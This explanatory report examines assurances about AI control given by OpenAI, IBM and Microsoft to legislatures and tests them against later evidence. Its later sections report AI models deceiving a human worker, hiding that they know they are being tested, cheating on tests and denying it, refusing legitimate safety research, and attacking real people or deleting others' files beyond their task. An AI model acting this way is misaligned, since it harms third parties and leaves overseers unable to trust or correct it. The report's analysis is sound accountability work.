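# What AI companies told legislatures about controlling AI, and how those assurances held up

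## How testimony works and how a claim about control is checked

Since 2022, AI companies and firms that invest in them have given evidence to the US Congress, the UK Parliament and the institutions of the European Union as lawmakers considered whether and how to regulate AI. Their evidence covered jobs, privacy, national security and control. On control, executives told legislators that AI is a tool, that it stays within limits people set, that it refuses harmful requests, or that its makers can correct it quickly when something goes wrong. Here, *assurance* means a statement to a legislature that an AI system is bounded, predictable, correctable or under human control. Legislators cannot inspect the system during a hearing, so they depend heavily on the witness being honest and on someone at the company knowing enough to make the promise.

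A *model* is the program at the core of an AI product. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, using large amounts of text or other data, until it produces useful output. An *agent* is a model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites. Developers often test agents in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to isolate the agent from outside systems. *Safeguards* are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from producing or doing harmful things. *Alignment* is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A model that does what its user wants still needs safeguards, because the user may want a weapon.

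### Testimony in the US Senate

The record of a Senate witness's testimony usually contains more than the witness says at the hearing. *Senate Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the sequence. Written testimony normally reaches the committee at least a day before the hearing, and committees seldom limit its length. At the hearing, the witness delivers a shortened version and senators ask questions. Some committees give each senator five minutes until everyone has had a turn. Afterwards, senators may send further questions, called questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. Committees usually publish all this, though not always soon. The printed record of one September 2023 hearing came out in 2025. A qualification that seems to be missing from a spoken answer may well be in the written testimony.

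Any senator may administer an oath. Most committees rarely ask for one at hearings on legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service, and sworn testimony is more common at investigations and confirmations. Some AI witnesses have testified under oath. In September 2023, for example, a subcommittee chair swore in witnesses from NVIDIA and Microsoft "as is our custom", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

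A witness who lies to Congress can commit a federal crime even without taking an oath. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) describes two relevant offences: perjury, which requires an oath, and the general false-statements offence, which does not and covers writing as well as speech. Each normally carries up to five years in prison. Courts have convicted corporations of making false statements, but rarely if ever of perjury. In Congress, the false-statements offence applies only to administrative business, such as procurement, and to a committee's "investigations and reviews". The Congressional Research Service describes the offence as covering congressional hearings, but a defence lawyer might still argue that a session held to collect ideas for a bill is neither an investigation nor a review.

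For both crimes, the falsehood must be material, meaning capable of influencing the body that hears it. Prosecutors must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or, for perjury, did not believe it. So an executive who sincerely tells senators that a system cannot do something, and later turns out to be wrong, has committed neither crime.

Literal truth is also a defence to perjury, even when the answer misleads. In the leading case, a man named Bronston was asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He had, but he replied only that his company had once had one, which was true but did not answer the question. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, reasoning that the questioner should respond to an evasive answer by asking a more precise question. An assurance about AI can mislead in the same way when a company is asked about the technology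 as a whole and gives an answer that is true of one product.

### Evidence to UK select committees

Select committees are cross-party groups of parliamentarians that examine a policy area and report on it. An inquiry usually opens with a public call for written evidence, which anyone, including a company, may answer. The committee then invites some witnesses to give oral evidence. The House of Commons tells them to expect questions, no slides, and usually no opening statement (*Guidance for giving written or oral evidence*, 2022). A company therefore chooses its own subject only in its written evidence. Witnesses can still prepare for some questions, at least in the House of Lords, which normally sends them a list of likely questions in the week before (House of Lords, 2018).

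Committees can take evidence on oath, which exposes the witness to the law of perjury, but they rarely do. Without an oath, knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House, which the Committee of Privileges may investigate. Parliamentary privilege generally prevents anyone from using evidence formally given to a committee to bring civil or criminal proceedings, so an investor who relied on a witness's answer to MPs could not sue over it. A witness who discovers a mistake should tell the committee's staff. Corrections to a transcript appear as a footnote or a separate document, so anyone checking an old claim has to look for those as well.

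It is unclear how much practical effect a finding of contempt has. Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, refused to appear before a Commons committee even after the House ordered him to. *Will they come when you do call for them?* reports that the House formally admonished him in April 2019 and that less than four months later he became the Prime Minister's chief political adviser. In January 2025 a committee chair told a representative of the fashion retailer Shein that a reluctance to answer basic questions had "bordered on contempt", as Jones and Ludlam report in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*. Both episodes involved reluctant witnesses, so they give little idea of what would happen to a company that talked freely but misled MPs on a technical point.

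### Hearings and submissions in the EU

The European Commission normally proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must then agree to them. Companies try to influence all three through meetings, position papers, consultation replies and parliamentary hearings. Much of what they say therefore appears only in written documents, and some of it was never meant for the public.

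Oaths play almost no part in testimony to the European Parliament. The Parliament can set up a committee of inquiry to investigate breaches or maladministration of EU law, and the European Parliament's *Rule 215* (2025) allows its President to invite witnesses before such a committee to testify under oath. Witnesses can decline, but the refusal goes on the record. David Martin, the member in charge of a proposal to strengthen these inquiries, told the European Parliament (2012) that an earlier inquiry, into the insurer Equitable Life, could not impose any consequences for false testimony. Nine years later, the Parliament still had not obtained the consent it needed from the Commission or the Council for a reform, according to *The European Parliament's investigative powers* (2021).

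A company that misleads the EU institutions mainly risks losing its place on the transparency register, a public list of organisations that lobby them. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) contains the register's code of conduct. Registrants must not seek decisions dishonestly, and the information they provide when registering and later when lobbying must be accurate and not misleading. The register's secretariat can remove an organisation that breaks the code and bar it from registering again for up to two years. The agreement has two gaps that matter for AI. It does not cover replies to a direct and specific request from an institution for facts, data or expertise. Complaints must also be made within a year of the alleged breach, and a false claim about AI may take longer than that to disprove.

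The Parliament has been more willing to punish absence. In February 2024 it withdrew 14 long-term access badges from Amazon's lobbyists because the company had repeatedly refused to take part in its work, according to the European Parliament's *14 long-term access badges for representatives of Amazon revoked*. The administration moved to restore the badges after Amazon attended a hearing in January 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026). Under rule changes published in 2025, the Parliament now expects anyone a committee invites to cooperate (European Parliament, 2025). A proposal to let it summon company directors did not win a majority, according to AK Europa's *New legislative period*.

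### Four meanings of "controllable"

These rules are aimed at dishonesty and non-attendance. Checking whether an honest assurance was also correct is a separate task, which requires comparing the words with what happened. The first difficulty is that a witness who says people "control" a system may mean any of four things.

- *Bounded*: the system can do only certain things. A lift moves between the floors of its shaft and cannot turn out into the street, whoever presses the buttons.
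- *Predictable*: people know its behaviour beforehand. A harbour's tide table gives the time of high water months ahead.
- *Correctable*: people can fix its faults. A café owner who chalks up the wrong price wipes the board and writes the right one.
- *Stoppable*: people can halt the system or withdraw it. An escalator has a red button at the bottom.

Predicting a system, stopping it, limiting what it can do and repairing it are different abilities, and people often have one without another. They can predict a tide from a table, but they can't stop it. A lottery machine can draw only the numbers on its balls, but its owners take great care that nobody can predict which. An AI developer may be able to switch off a model on its own servers within minutes without knowing how to repair the fault that made this necessary. Or it may have limited the model to producing text without knowing what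 the text will say.

A witness who has evidence for one kind of control can therefore mislead a committee without saying anything false, if the committee thinks the witness is promising another kind.

Being able to turn a system off limits the damage it can do, but only if somebody notices the problem in time and the people who rely on the system can manage without it. A hospital that depends on software for its drug orders will hesitate to shut it down, and the harm continues while it hesitates. Stopping a system also doesn't undo harm already done, just as an escalator's emergency stop button doesn't help someone who has already fallen. The ability to stop a system is most useful when the system is also predictable enough for someone to know when to stop it.

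### Checking an assurance

Each case goes through the same steps.

1. Take the exact words from the transcript or written statement, together with the sentences on either side.
2. Establish which system and which period they covered. "Our product today" is a much smaller claim than "AI".
3. Note the conditions, including any that appear only in the written testimony or in later answers.
4. Look at what the company was publishing at the time, such as research papers, usage policies and system cards (a developer's published report on a model's tests, abilities and risks).
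5. Follow what happened afterwards: incidents, new abilities, later safety reports.
6. Decide which part of the claim held and which part failed, keeping the four meanings of control apart.

Steps 4 and 5 can give different answers. If a company's own papers contradicted its witness on the day of the hearing, the question is whether the witness was candid, or at least had read them. When the contradiction came from events two years later, it matters more how far anyone could have foreseen those events.

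Suppose the head of a software firm tells a committee in March 2024, "Our refund assistant cannot pay out more than $100 without a manager's approval, and we fix any error within a day." The statement covers one product as it existed that month. It includes a claim that the assistant is bounded, which depends on a manager's approval, and an unconditional claim that it is correctable. Now suppose the firm's help page, published before the testimony, told customers that the system automatically approved a request if no manager responded within ten minutes. The assistant could then pay out $300 without anyone having looked at the request, so the claim that it was bounded was already false when the executive made it.

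Suppose also that in June a customer finds that the assistant will grant three separate $100 refunds on a single $300 order. The limit holds literally, since no single payment exceeded $100, but it has failed to prevent large unauthorised refunds, which is presumably what the committee cared about. The firm blocks the trick in six hours, but three weeks later somebody gets the same result with gift vouchers. The firm fixed the reported error within a day but not the weakness behind it, and a fair verdict has to include both facts. It should also note that the example doesn't test whether the firm could switch the assistant off, because the witness made no claim about that.

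This method only works on explicit claims, so the cases come from witnesses who said something definite enough to test. That is a little unfair to them, since a witness who spoke only of "responsible innovation" escapes scrutiny. It also means that the cases cannot show how often AI companies' assurances are wrong in general.

Failures are also easier to find in hindsight than successes. An AI system that breaks out of its limits generates an incident report and probably some headlines, but nobody thinks to record that a system stayed within its limits for three years. Knowing the outcome makes it look more foreseeable than it was, which is a reason to judge what a witness should have said more by the company's publications at the time than by later events.

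Finally, many witnesses gave reassurances and warnings at the same hearing, as both company witnesses did in September 2023. A single quotation can make such a witness look complacent or alarmed, depending on which one is chosen. The warning counts as evidence that the witness was candid, but it does not excuse a specific assurance that was false. A legislator who remembered only the reassurance was not necessarily inattentive.

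## OpenAI and IBM, 2023: the claim that AI is a tool under human control

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a planned series of hearings on AI. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and read by software that cloned his voice. Three witnesses then took the oath (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*): Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of current AI methods. The senators were mostly friendly. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

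Both company witnesses called AI a tool and said people control it. They used the claim for different purposes, and Altman's version has held up better than Montgomery's.

### An answer about jobs

Blumenthal read out an old sentence of Altman's, which described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

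Altman said AI's effects on jobs were hard to predict, but he expected better jobs to follow. He said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and as "a tool that people have a great deal of control over". He added that GPT-4 was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, although he thought it would automate some jobs entirely.

Altman's remark about a tool under human control referred to GPT-4, and he used it to support a forecast that workers would do parts of their jobs faster with the model. Blumenthal had not asked whether developers might lose control of an AI system. Quoting the remark as OpenAI's guarantee that AI will stay under control overstates what Altman said.

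Altman used the word "tool" more broadly later in the hearing. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked about police seeking warrants on the strength of a model's predictions, Altman called AI systems "tools that humans use to make human judgments" and said nobody should face prosecution because of an AI's output. He was partly describing how people use AI and partly asking them not to hand their judgment over to it, which they can do. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was worried about fake election information, that users can change, check or discard what ChatGPT writes, and he mentioned in passing that the model refuses some requests.

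It is unclear what kind of control "a great deal of control" refers to. The closest is probably *bounded*, meaning that GPT-4 does what its user directs and does not start projects of its own. The phrase certainly didn't mean *predictable*. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told the committee that OpenAI could not anticipate every abuse or failure of its technology, largely because the systems were "still human-directed". They try to follow instructions, and millions of users will give instructions that nobody at OpenAI has imagined. In the written version, then, the fact that GPT-4 is a tool is a reason to expect surprises, a point that senators who only listened would have missed. The word "still" also suggests that Altman could imagine systems that were not human-directed.

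### "Within our control today"

Montgomery's claim was broader and more central to her argument. "AI is just a tool," she said in her opening statement, and tools serve different purposes. She therefore argued that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, rather than the technology itself. IBM called this "precision regulation". Towards the end she rejected both the old Silicon Valley habit of moving fast and breaking things and the opposite course of slamming on the brakes, and then said, "These systems are within our control today, as are the solutions."

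Montgomery didn't say which systems she meant. IBM sells to businesses, and she told the senators that it filters personal information out of its language models and that a developer can monitor a model's behaviour for as long as the model is in use. As a statement about IBM's own products, her claim of control is plausible and hard for an outsider to test. But she had just been talking about "the era of AI", in a room full of people who had come to discuss ChatGPT, so most listeners would have taken her to mean AI in general. She also didn't explain whether "our" control meant IBM's, the industry's or everybody's.

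The vagueness mattered because the claim supported a position on legislation. Senator Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether the United States needed an agency to regulate the technology, and she said she didn't think so. When he asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, she said potentially, for some of them. Graham said he could not understand how anyone could think an agency was unnecessary for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. If people already have the systems under control, existing regulators may well be enough and IBM's proposal looks sensible, but without that premise it looks rather inadequate.

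Marcus spoke next and contradicted her. "We have built machines that are like bulls in a china shop," he said, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control." He added that even their makers did not entirely understand how they worked. Many of his examples were about reliability, such as a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. These are evidence that AI is unpredictable, but they do not show that it is not a tool, since tools can be unreliable.

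Two of Marcus's other examples are harder to reconcile with Montgomery's claim. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of plug-ins for ChatGPT, outside developers had built AutoGPT, software that gave a model direct internet access, the ability to write code and more power to act automatically. Marcus said it frightened him and that somebody outside the company should have checked it for security problems first. A developer may be confident about what its model does in a chat window, but that gives legislators little evidence of what the model will do once outsiders connect it to other software.

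The other example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that had advised a journalist to get divorced. Marcus said that he would have withdrawn it temporarily, and that Microsoft had not. If so, Sydney was under control in the sense that Microsoft could have stopped it, but Microsoft chose to leave it running. A system can therefore be "within our control" even when nobody is exercising that control.

Marcus and Montgomery were disagreeing about systems that people were already using in May 2023. Marcus suggested that AI able to match people generally might be 50 years away, and he said that long-term risks were not "where we are right now". It would therefore be wrong to say that Montgomery was right at the time and Marcus only saw further ahead.

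### Altman's warnings at the same hearing

After the answer about jobs, Marcus told the chair that Altman had never named his worst fear, and said he did not believe it was unemployment. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong", but he did not explain how.

Altman was more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make. He wanted an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Independent experts would audit compliance, and each model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control "into the wild". He suggested two other possible thresholds to Ossoff: the ability to manipulate people's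 beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

Nobody tests ordinary tools to see whether they can escape, so Altman's proposed test makes sense only if AI may one day stop being just a tool, and he more or less said so. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that a licensing scheme was meant for the systems that would come on the way to *artificial general intelligence*, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, rather than for what models could do in 2023. He did not know how far off those more capable systems were, but said "maybe not" very far.

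He also expected OpenAI to lose its bearings now and then. Senator Josh Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman opposed a pause set by the calendar, but said there would be times when the company found something it did not understand and really did need to stop. (Hendrix's rush transcript runs this answer together with Hawley's question, under Hawley's name, but the words are plainly Altman's.)

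Altman's position suited OpenAI, since it treated the product on sale as a mere tool and placed the danger in future systems, where a licensing regime might keep out smaller competitors. But he asked Congress to put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and to spare start-ups. Marcus said he fully agreed, and warned against rules so burdensome that only the big companies could comply. Whatever his motives, Altman gave the senators enough information to see that his reassurance was temporary. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman and had no reason to flatter him, told them that Altman's fears were visibly sincere.

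### The system card and the six months of testing

Altman defended GPT-4's safety mainly by describing how OpenAI had tested it. He said the company had spent more than six months evaluating and improving the model before release, and had hired outside experts for *red teaming*, in which people try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the problems they find. His written testimony repeatedly cites the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI had published in March 2023.

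OpenAI was more cautious in the GPT-4 system card. Under "risky emergent behaviors", it wrote that more powerful models often develop new abilities. It was most concerned about models making and acting on long-term plans, gathering power and resources, and becoming increasingly "agentic". OpenAI used "agentic" to describe systems that could, among other things, accomplish goals nobody had concretely specified, and it said the term did not imply that they were human-like or conscious. The distinction Altman drew for the senators, between a tool and a creature, leaves out an important possibility, because something can pursue goals without being a creature. The systems that worry safety researchers fit neither category very well.

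OpenAI had also asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, to test whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 was ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, however, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

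The overall result supports Altman's description of GPT-4 as it stood in 2023, with limits that OpenAI acknowledged. ARC tested early versions and could not give them extra training for the task. The released version was better at solving problems, and weakness in that area was one of the things that had held the earlier versions back. Altman's written testimony gave the test one sentence and left out the outcome. He is unlikely to have been hiding it, since it helped his case. But the committee was about to hear him propose a self-replication test for future models, and it might have found it useful to know that ARC had already run one and what the result was.

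Six months of testing is also better evidence of effort than of safety. What testers learn depends on whether they can bring out a model's abilities and tendencies, which has become harder since 2023.

### When a model notices the test

Researchers call it *evaluation awareness* when a model recognises that it is in a test and not in real use. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has explained that a model that can deceive people and can also tell when they are testing it might look harmless in every test and act differently after release. The developer could then run evaluations for years and still learn mainly how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

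*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports early signs that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 suspected it was being tested. In behavioural audits, a later model, Sonnet 4.5, voiced this suspicion 10 to 15% of the time, compared with 1 to 3% for its predecessors. Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

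The highest figure so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In 96% of runs in one of its pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure includes every run in which the question came up, whether or not the model concluded that it was in a test or changed its behavior as a result.

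Those differences matter a good deal. If a model suspects it is being tested during almost every task, including real ones, its suspicion doesn't distinguish tests from real tasks, and its behaviour in the laboratory may still be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A model that can tell tests from real tasks is the dangerous case. The 96% figure is therefore alarming, but less conclusive than it looks.

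Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to the dangerous case. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, reviewers looked for awareness of being tested, using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. They connected that awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. But cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. Without that estimate, readers of the system card cannot tell how much to discount its good results.

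Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants inside an AI company. None of the models could reliably distinguish records of these tests from records of real deployment. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, which is evidence in the industry's favour. However, two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in legitimate safety research, which was a harmless failure but not one that people expect from a tool.

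AISI, a government tester, later found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage spontaneously, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested. XenoSpectrum reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) that both AISI and the developer, Anthropic, regard Claude Mythos 5 as the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether its successors behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

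Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security exercise in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model treated this belief as permission to attack, whereas testers usually worry that a model will behave well because it thinks it is in a test.

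OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 may still have been sound. The clearest reports of evaluation awareness concern later models, and ARC was testing what GPT-4 could do, which is easier to establish than what a model would do. Evaluation awareness undermines a capability test only if the model underperforms on purpose. Models can sometimes do that when told to, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI research by the law firm CMS. As of January 2026, AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously doing so or trying to replicate themselves. OpenAI's assurance that it had tested GPT-4 for six months was therefore better in 2023 than the same assurance would be from a company releasing a model today.

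### Whether later models behave like tools

One rough test of Altman's description is whether the systems that came after GPT-4 stay within the limits people set for them. A tool doesn't work around its owner's instructions, so if a model breaks a limit to finish a task, the person who set that limit has less than "a great deal of control".

By 2025 researchers were treating covert rule-breaking by AI models as a fault that training had to remove, a problem earlier kinds of software had not posed. *AI safety at the frontier* (2025), a digest of research papers, describes a project in which researchers built about 950 artificial situations designed to tempt a model into breaking rules covertly. They used these to train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consult a set of safety principles before acting.

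The evidence from 2026 is more direct. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. In one case, the testers had made a configuration mistake that left the task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

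A defender of the "tool" description could reasonably reply that these models may have been doing what they were built to do, which was to get the highest score, and that the testers had failed to say which methods were off limits. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested a similar explanation. He gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 attempts audited individually. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating. He then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search the internet for answers, and finally gave them a list of prohibited methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

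A few sentences of plain-English instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, which a defender of Altman could call a great deal of control. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning than before. Some of the cheating also changed form, as models searched the web less and probed the test infrastructure more. A user who rereads the instructions and finds nothing missing still can't tell whether their model will follow them.

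The investigation of Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI is a tool. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A vague instruction cannot explain those attacks. They found similar results in other companies' models. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on OpenAI's models had also taken unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation.

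AI agents also cheat outside cybersecurity exercises. In December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker that includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, assigned to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

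The rates in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* vary widely. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds the figures for Anthropic's models and the two worst performers.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
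| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | InternetUA |

Whether AI is a tool therefore now depends on the model. GPT-6.2 Astra came close to behaving like one in these scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often than not. Even models from a single company, Google DeepMind, differ widely. Some of the strongest models cheat least, which suggests that cheating is not an unavoidable consequence of capability.

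Even at a 0.8% rate, a business that gave such an agent 1,000 tasks a day could expect about eight instances of cheating daily, if its tasks resembled Gray Swan's, and it would have to find them. Evaluation awareness also casts doubt on the figure, since a model that recognises a test of honesty has an obvious reason to be honest. Cheating can also affect more than test scores. The July 2026 episode in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems began as an attempt to find the answers to an evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for AISI, says that developers still cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

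### The defence that they meant the systems of 2023

Altman's claim was about GPT-4, and Montgomery's was about "today". Neither witness promised anything about 2026, so it would be unfair to refute them with models that did not exist when they spoke.

This defence mostly works for Altman. GPT-4 answered people's requests, and ARC had found it ineffective at keeping itself running without human help. He told the same senators that later systems would be different, and he proposed a test for one way they might escape their makers. The evidence of the past two years supports his warnings more than it refutes his reassurance.

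Blumenthal was asking about jobs in the long term, but Altman supported his hopeful forecast by describing a current model. If "tool" was accurate only for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, it could not support a prediction about later decades. Altman partly conceded this when Marcus pressed him, agreeing that "very powerful systems" would change the landscape, but he was more optimistic about what people would find to do.

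The defence is much weaker for Montgomery. The word "today" helps only if the claim was true that day, when AutoGPT was already available and OpenAI was telling the same committee in writing that it could not anticipate every failure. She could truthfully have claimed only that a company can stop a system it runs on its own servers, as OpenAI ran its most capable models, because it can watch for misuse and cut off a user.

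She also used the condition of AI in May 2023 to argue against regulating the technology itself, although the legislation would govern whatever IBM's competitors built next. Even if AI was under control at the time, that was a poor reason not to prepare for later systems. Senator Cory Booker made a similar point near the end of the hearing. He said nobody could yet see all the highest-risk uses, and asked whether she could therefore imagine the need for a specialised, nimble agency. "Oh, absolutely," she said, and she encouraged Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to understand emerging risks.

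## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023: the claim that chatbots refuse harmful requests

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft both told the Senate that their chatbots refuse harmful requests, and both used self-harm as an example. The safeguards they described existed and suited people who openly ask for something harmful, but they were much less suited to people whose distress emerges gradually over weeks of conversation.

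### Altman on what GPT-4 refuses

In his opening statement in May 2023, Altman said GPT-4 was more likely to answer helpfully and truthfully and to "refuse harmful requests" than "any other widely deployed model of similar capability", according to Hendrix's transcript. This claim could be true even if GPT-4 often complied with harmful requests, as long as comparable models complied more often. Few models had similar capability at the time.

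Senator Hirono asked him what he considered a harmful request. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he named violent content, "content that's encouraging self-harm" and adult content. He added that OpenAI did not think all adult content was harmful, but refused all of it because it could not reliably identify the harmful kind.

A company can refuse every request for erotica with little risk to anyone's safety, but a chatbot that refused every conversation about suicide would also turn away the bereaved, student nurses and people looking for help. It has to distinguish these conversations from harmful ones, and Altman had just said OpenAI could not make such distinctions reliably enough with adult content.

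Marcus told Hirono that she had found the central scientific problem. He said nobody knew how to build a system that understands the full breadth of harm. Developers collected labelled examples and checked whether a new request resembled them, which he said was "not broad enough". In his opening statement, he had also mentioned a death in which a chatbot not made by OpenAI seemed to have played a part. The chatbot had never referred the person to human help.

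Altman's written testimony was more exact than his spoken answers. He wrote that GPT-4 refused "more than 99% of the time" when users asked for content that OpenAI's usage policies disallowed. In a passage on children's safety, he wrote that it was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to such requests. He acknowledged in both places that the systems were imperfect.

OpenAI had published the 82% figure two months earlier, when it announced GPT-4. The same announcement said that GPT-4 followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5 on *sensitive* requests, such as those about medical advice and self-harm. The passage on children's safety gave the senators only the 82% figure. The distinction between sensitive and disallowed requests matters because a teenager who says that life is pointless has not asked for disallowed content, and a legislator cannot tell from the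 99% figure how the chatbot will reply.

### Smith on how Bing Chat handles a question about suicide

In September 2023 Senator Hawley asked Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what the company did to protect children who used Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine. Smith said Microsoft was working hard to make sure that "in most cases" nobody, especially no child, could use the chatbot to harm themselves or anyone else. When Hawley asked how, Smith said there were "two things around a model", a classifier and what Microsoft called Meta-Prompts. He said little about how these parts work, but systems of this kind generally follow the same steps.

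1. The user sends a message. A *classifier*, a program that developers have trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, reads it and estimates how likely it is to concern, say, self-harm.
2. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system treats the message as a match. Smith's examples were a person asking how to commit suicide that night and a person asking how to blow up a school.
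3. The system then relies on instructions that the company has written in ordinary language, which the model receives along with the user's words. These are the Meta-Prompts.
4. The model follows the instructions and does not answer the question. If the question is about suicide, Smith said, it "typically" encourages the person to get mental health assistance and tells them how. If it is about a bomb, the model refuses.

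The company has to decide where to set the classifier's threshold. A lower threshold detects more people in danger, but it also makes the classifier more likely to interrupt a pupil writing an essay on *Hamlet*.

Smith claimed that the chatbot had limits, and he fairly qualified the claim with "in most cases" and "typically". He also told Hawley that the design would improve. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he thought the minimum age was 12 or 13, said that checking it typically involved a parent's permission, and could not remember exactly how that worked. Hawley's impression was that Bing Chat had no enforceable age check.

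Later evidence supports Smith on the kind of question he used as an example. In a study published in August 2025, researchers from RAND, a policy research institute, asked ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude ever directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous. The chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The study didn't cover Microsoft's chatbot, but Smith had described his design as close to best practice across the industry.

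### Dangers that build up over a conversation

Checking each message separately works when a single message reveals the danger. Suppose a classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 and intervenes at 0.8. A boy writes that he is sleeping badly, then that he has left the football team. A few days later he says his family would manage fine without him, and the week after that he asks for help deciding which friend should have his guitar. None of these messages scores above 0.4, so the classifier never intervenes, although a friend who had heard all four would be worried.

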